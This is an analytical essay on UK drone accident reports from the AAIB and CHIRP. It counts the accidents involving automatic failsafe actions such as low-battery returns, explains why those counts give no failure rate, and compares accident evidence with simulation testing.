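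A fuller investigation can find how a failure began. Unmanned Airspace's *UK’s AAIB publishes reports on UAS accidents* describes a Sky Mantis drone that lost electrical power and fell 20 m at St Albans in July 2022. Scorch marks on batteries from earlier flights showed that a connector had started to overheat at least three flights before the accident. A record-only entry might have left out the overheating, and the accident might then have looked like the one at Brandon in August 2025, when, according to the AAIB, a Matrice 300 fell without warning.

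Fuller reports can still depend on the operator's own work. In the AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026), the operator recovered the wreckage and found a fault in a navigation module it had built. The module handled both visual navigation and the switch to GPS if visual navigation failed, so one fault disabled both. The operator couldn't tell whether hardware or software caused the fault. The shared failure is useful evidence for keeping a backup separate from the system it backs up, although the finding comes from the company that designed the module.

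Record-only entries, which rest largely on the pilot's account, are good for finding similar accidents but poor for establishing causes. A pilot who missed a change of mode, for example, will honestly report that the drone stopped responding. The AAIB also doesn't decide how deeply to investigate by the seriousness of an injury alone, so the length of a report is a poor guide to the harm. DroneXL (2026) criticizes it for publishing only a record-only entry on an accident at Sheerness in which a police drone hit a cable and then injured a child. The AAIB replied that a full investigation was unlikely to produce new safety findings. Reserving full investigations for accidents that are likely to produce such findings is a reasonable way to use a small staff.

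Confidential reports cover mistakes that people might not admit under their own names. CHIRP removes anything that could identify the reporter before it publishes an account. One pilot left a drone hovering to film fireworks, switched off the controller and forgot about it. About 15 minutes later he saw his own drone coming down and took it for somebody else's. It seems to have clipped a parked car.

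The pilot had expected the drone to return home when it lost the signal. CHIRP's advisory board suggests that the drone was instead set to hover, and that it did so until the battery ran low and then landed. This explanation fits the reported events well, but the board had no flight log to confirm it. Reports like this are better evidence of what pilots misunderstand than of what the software did.

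### Counting automatic actions in British reports

The AAIB's nine record-only lists for December 2024 to May 2026 contain 41 entries, with accidents dated from 26 November 2024 to 26 May 2026. The share that involves an automatic protective action depends heavily on the counting rule:

| What counts | Entries | Share of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| The entry describes a protective action that started without a command | 3 | 7% |
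| As above, or a protection that the pilot had set or relied on did not work | 7 | 17% |
| As above, or a protective function may have caused a loss of power or height | 10 | 24% |

The narrowest rule is the safest, because it needs the least guesswork. It covers these three accidents:

- In January 2025, a Skylane 250 was touching down at Aylesbury under manual control when a wrong setting triggered an automatic return. According to the AAIB, the aircraft lifted off again and hit the ground.
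- In October 2025, a DJI M30T was flying back at low level near Kettering when its low-battery return started. It climbed into power lines before anyone cancelled the return, as the AAIB records.
- In December 2025, a pilot searching for a missing person at Willington cancelled another M30T's low-battery return. The AAIB reports that the drone then hit an unseen power line in manual flight.

The second rule adds two drones that failed to return after losing their radio links. In one case, at Horton-in-Ribblesdale, it isn't clear whether the pilot or the drone started the return. If the drone did, the narrow count rises to four. The rule also adds the Sutton power-line strike and a Mavic 3 that hit a tree in Lewisham, although the pilot reported to the AAIB that its obstacle sensors were supposed to be on.

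The widest rule adds three uncertain cases. A drone at Wokingham descended into trees after an overheating error, one at Finmere lost power to a motor after an out-of-range command, and one in Shropshire came down fast after warnings from its motor controllers. None of the rules includes cases like the one the AAIB describes at North Thoresby, where the pilot ordered a return and the drone did not respond.

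Other entries may involve an automatic action that the text doesn't mention. For example, drones at Gainsborough, on the AAIB's list, and in Westminster, in AAIB (2026), stopped responding to the controller. Entries can also change after publication, as when the AAIB added to the Sutton text two weeks later. The lists also leave out accidents with fuller reports, such as the Velos crash. Seven of the 41 entries concern model aircraft, and without them the narrow share is 3 in 34, or 9%.

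### Why the count gives no failure rate

The 7% is a share of reported accidents, not of flights or automatic actions. Two of the entries, Kettering and Willington, involve a low-battery return, but the entries don't show how many such returns took place, so we can't use them to calculate how often one ends in an accident. The rate would be one in 1,000 if British drones made 2,000 low-battery returns over those 18 months, and one in 100,000 if they made 200,000.

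Successful failsafes are mostly missing from the record. A pilot whose drone flies home on a weak battery and lands has no accident to report, and the British lists have no equivalent of AFRL's count of jets saved by Auto GCAS. Some accidents are probably missing too. A cyclist reported to CHIRP that a drone in "follow" mode had damaged their helmet. CHIRP's board said the collision should have been reported to the AAIB, but the report didn't make clear whether it had been.

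The entries also can't show whether pilots or failsafes make better decisions. At Kettering the drone hit the power lines during an automatic return, and at Willington the pilot hit one after cancelling the return. Manufacturers could provide much better evidence from flight logs by publishing how many automatic returns started, how many the pilot cancelled, and how many of each group ended in a crash. The comparison would still need care, because the circumstances in which pilots cancel returns probably differ from those in which they accept them.

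### Where simulations and accidents agree

In both the simulated crash in *Avis* and the real one at Aylesbury, a return started when the aircraft was almost on the ground, where finishing the landing would have been safer. One began with failed sensors and the other with a wrong setting, so fixing either cause alone would have left the other crash possible. A rule against starting a return just above the ground probably would have prevented both. Kettering shows a related danger a little higher up, where the climb at the start of a return can take a drone into cables.

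Testing and the accident record also both suggest that mode changes are dangerous. Avis found bugs by making sensors fail during these changes, and the Malloy T150 fell when its pilot switched out of an automatic return with the throttle too low. A test plan should therefore concentrate on the seconds before and after each mode change, including those made by the pilot.

Tests and accidents differ most in how components fail. Avis switched sensors off cleanly, but the batteries at Tilbury showed more charge than they had, and the lidar on Amazon's drones detected ground that wasn't there. When the manufacturer disconnected the radio modem in a test after the Velos crash, the drone held its last commands, whereas in the accident the commands had changed erratically. Fault tests should therefore include readings that freeze, drift, jump or disagree with each other, as well as readings that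 stop.

The surroundings also differed. Ten of the 41 British entries describe drones that hit a cable or a tree, while the Avis flights took place in a simulation with no obstacles or bad weather, so they could not reveal such collisions.

Simulation is better than accident records for finding faults that rarely appear or leave no trace. A pilot whose pause command failed would probably report only that the drone didn't respond, and a short accident entry would give a developer nothing to search for. In a simulator, the developer can repeat the flight until the fault appears, change the code and run the same test again.
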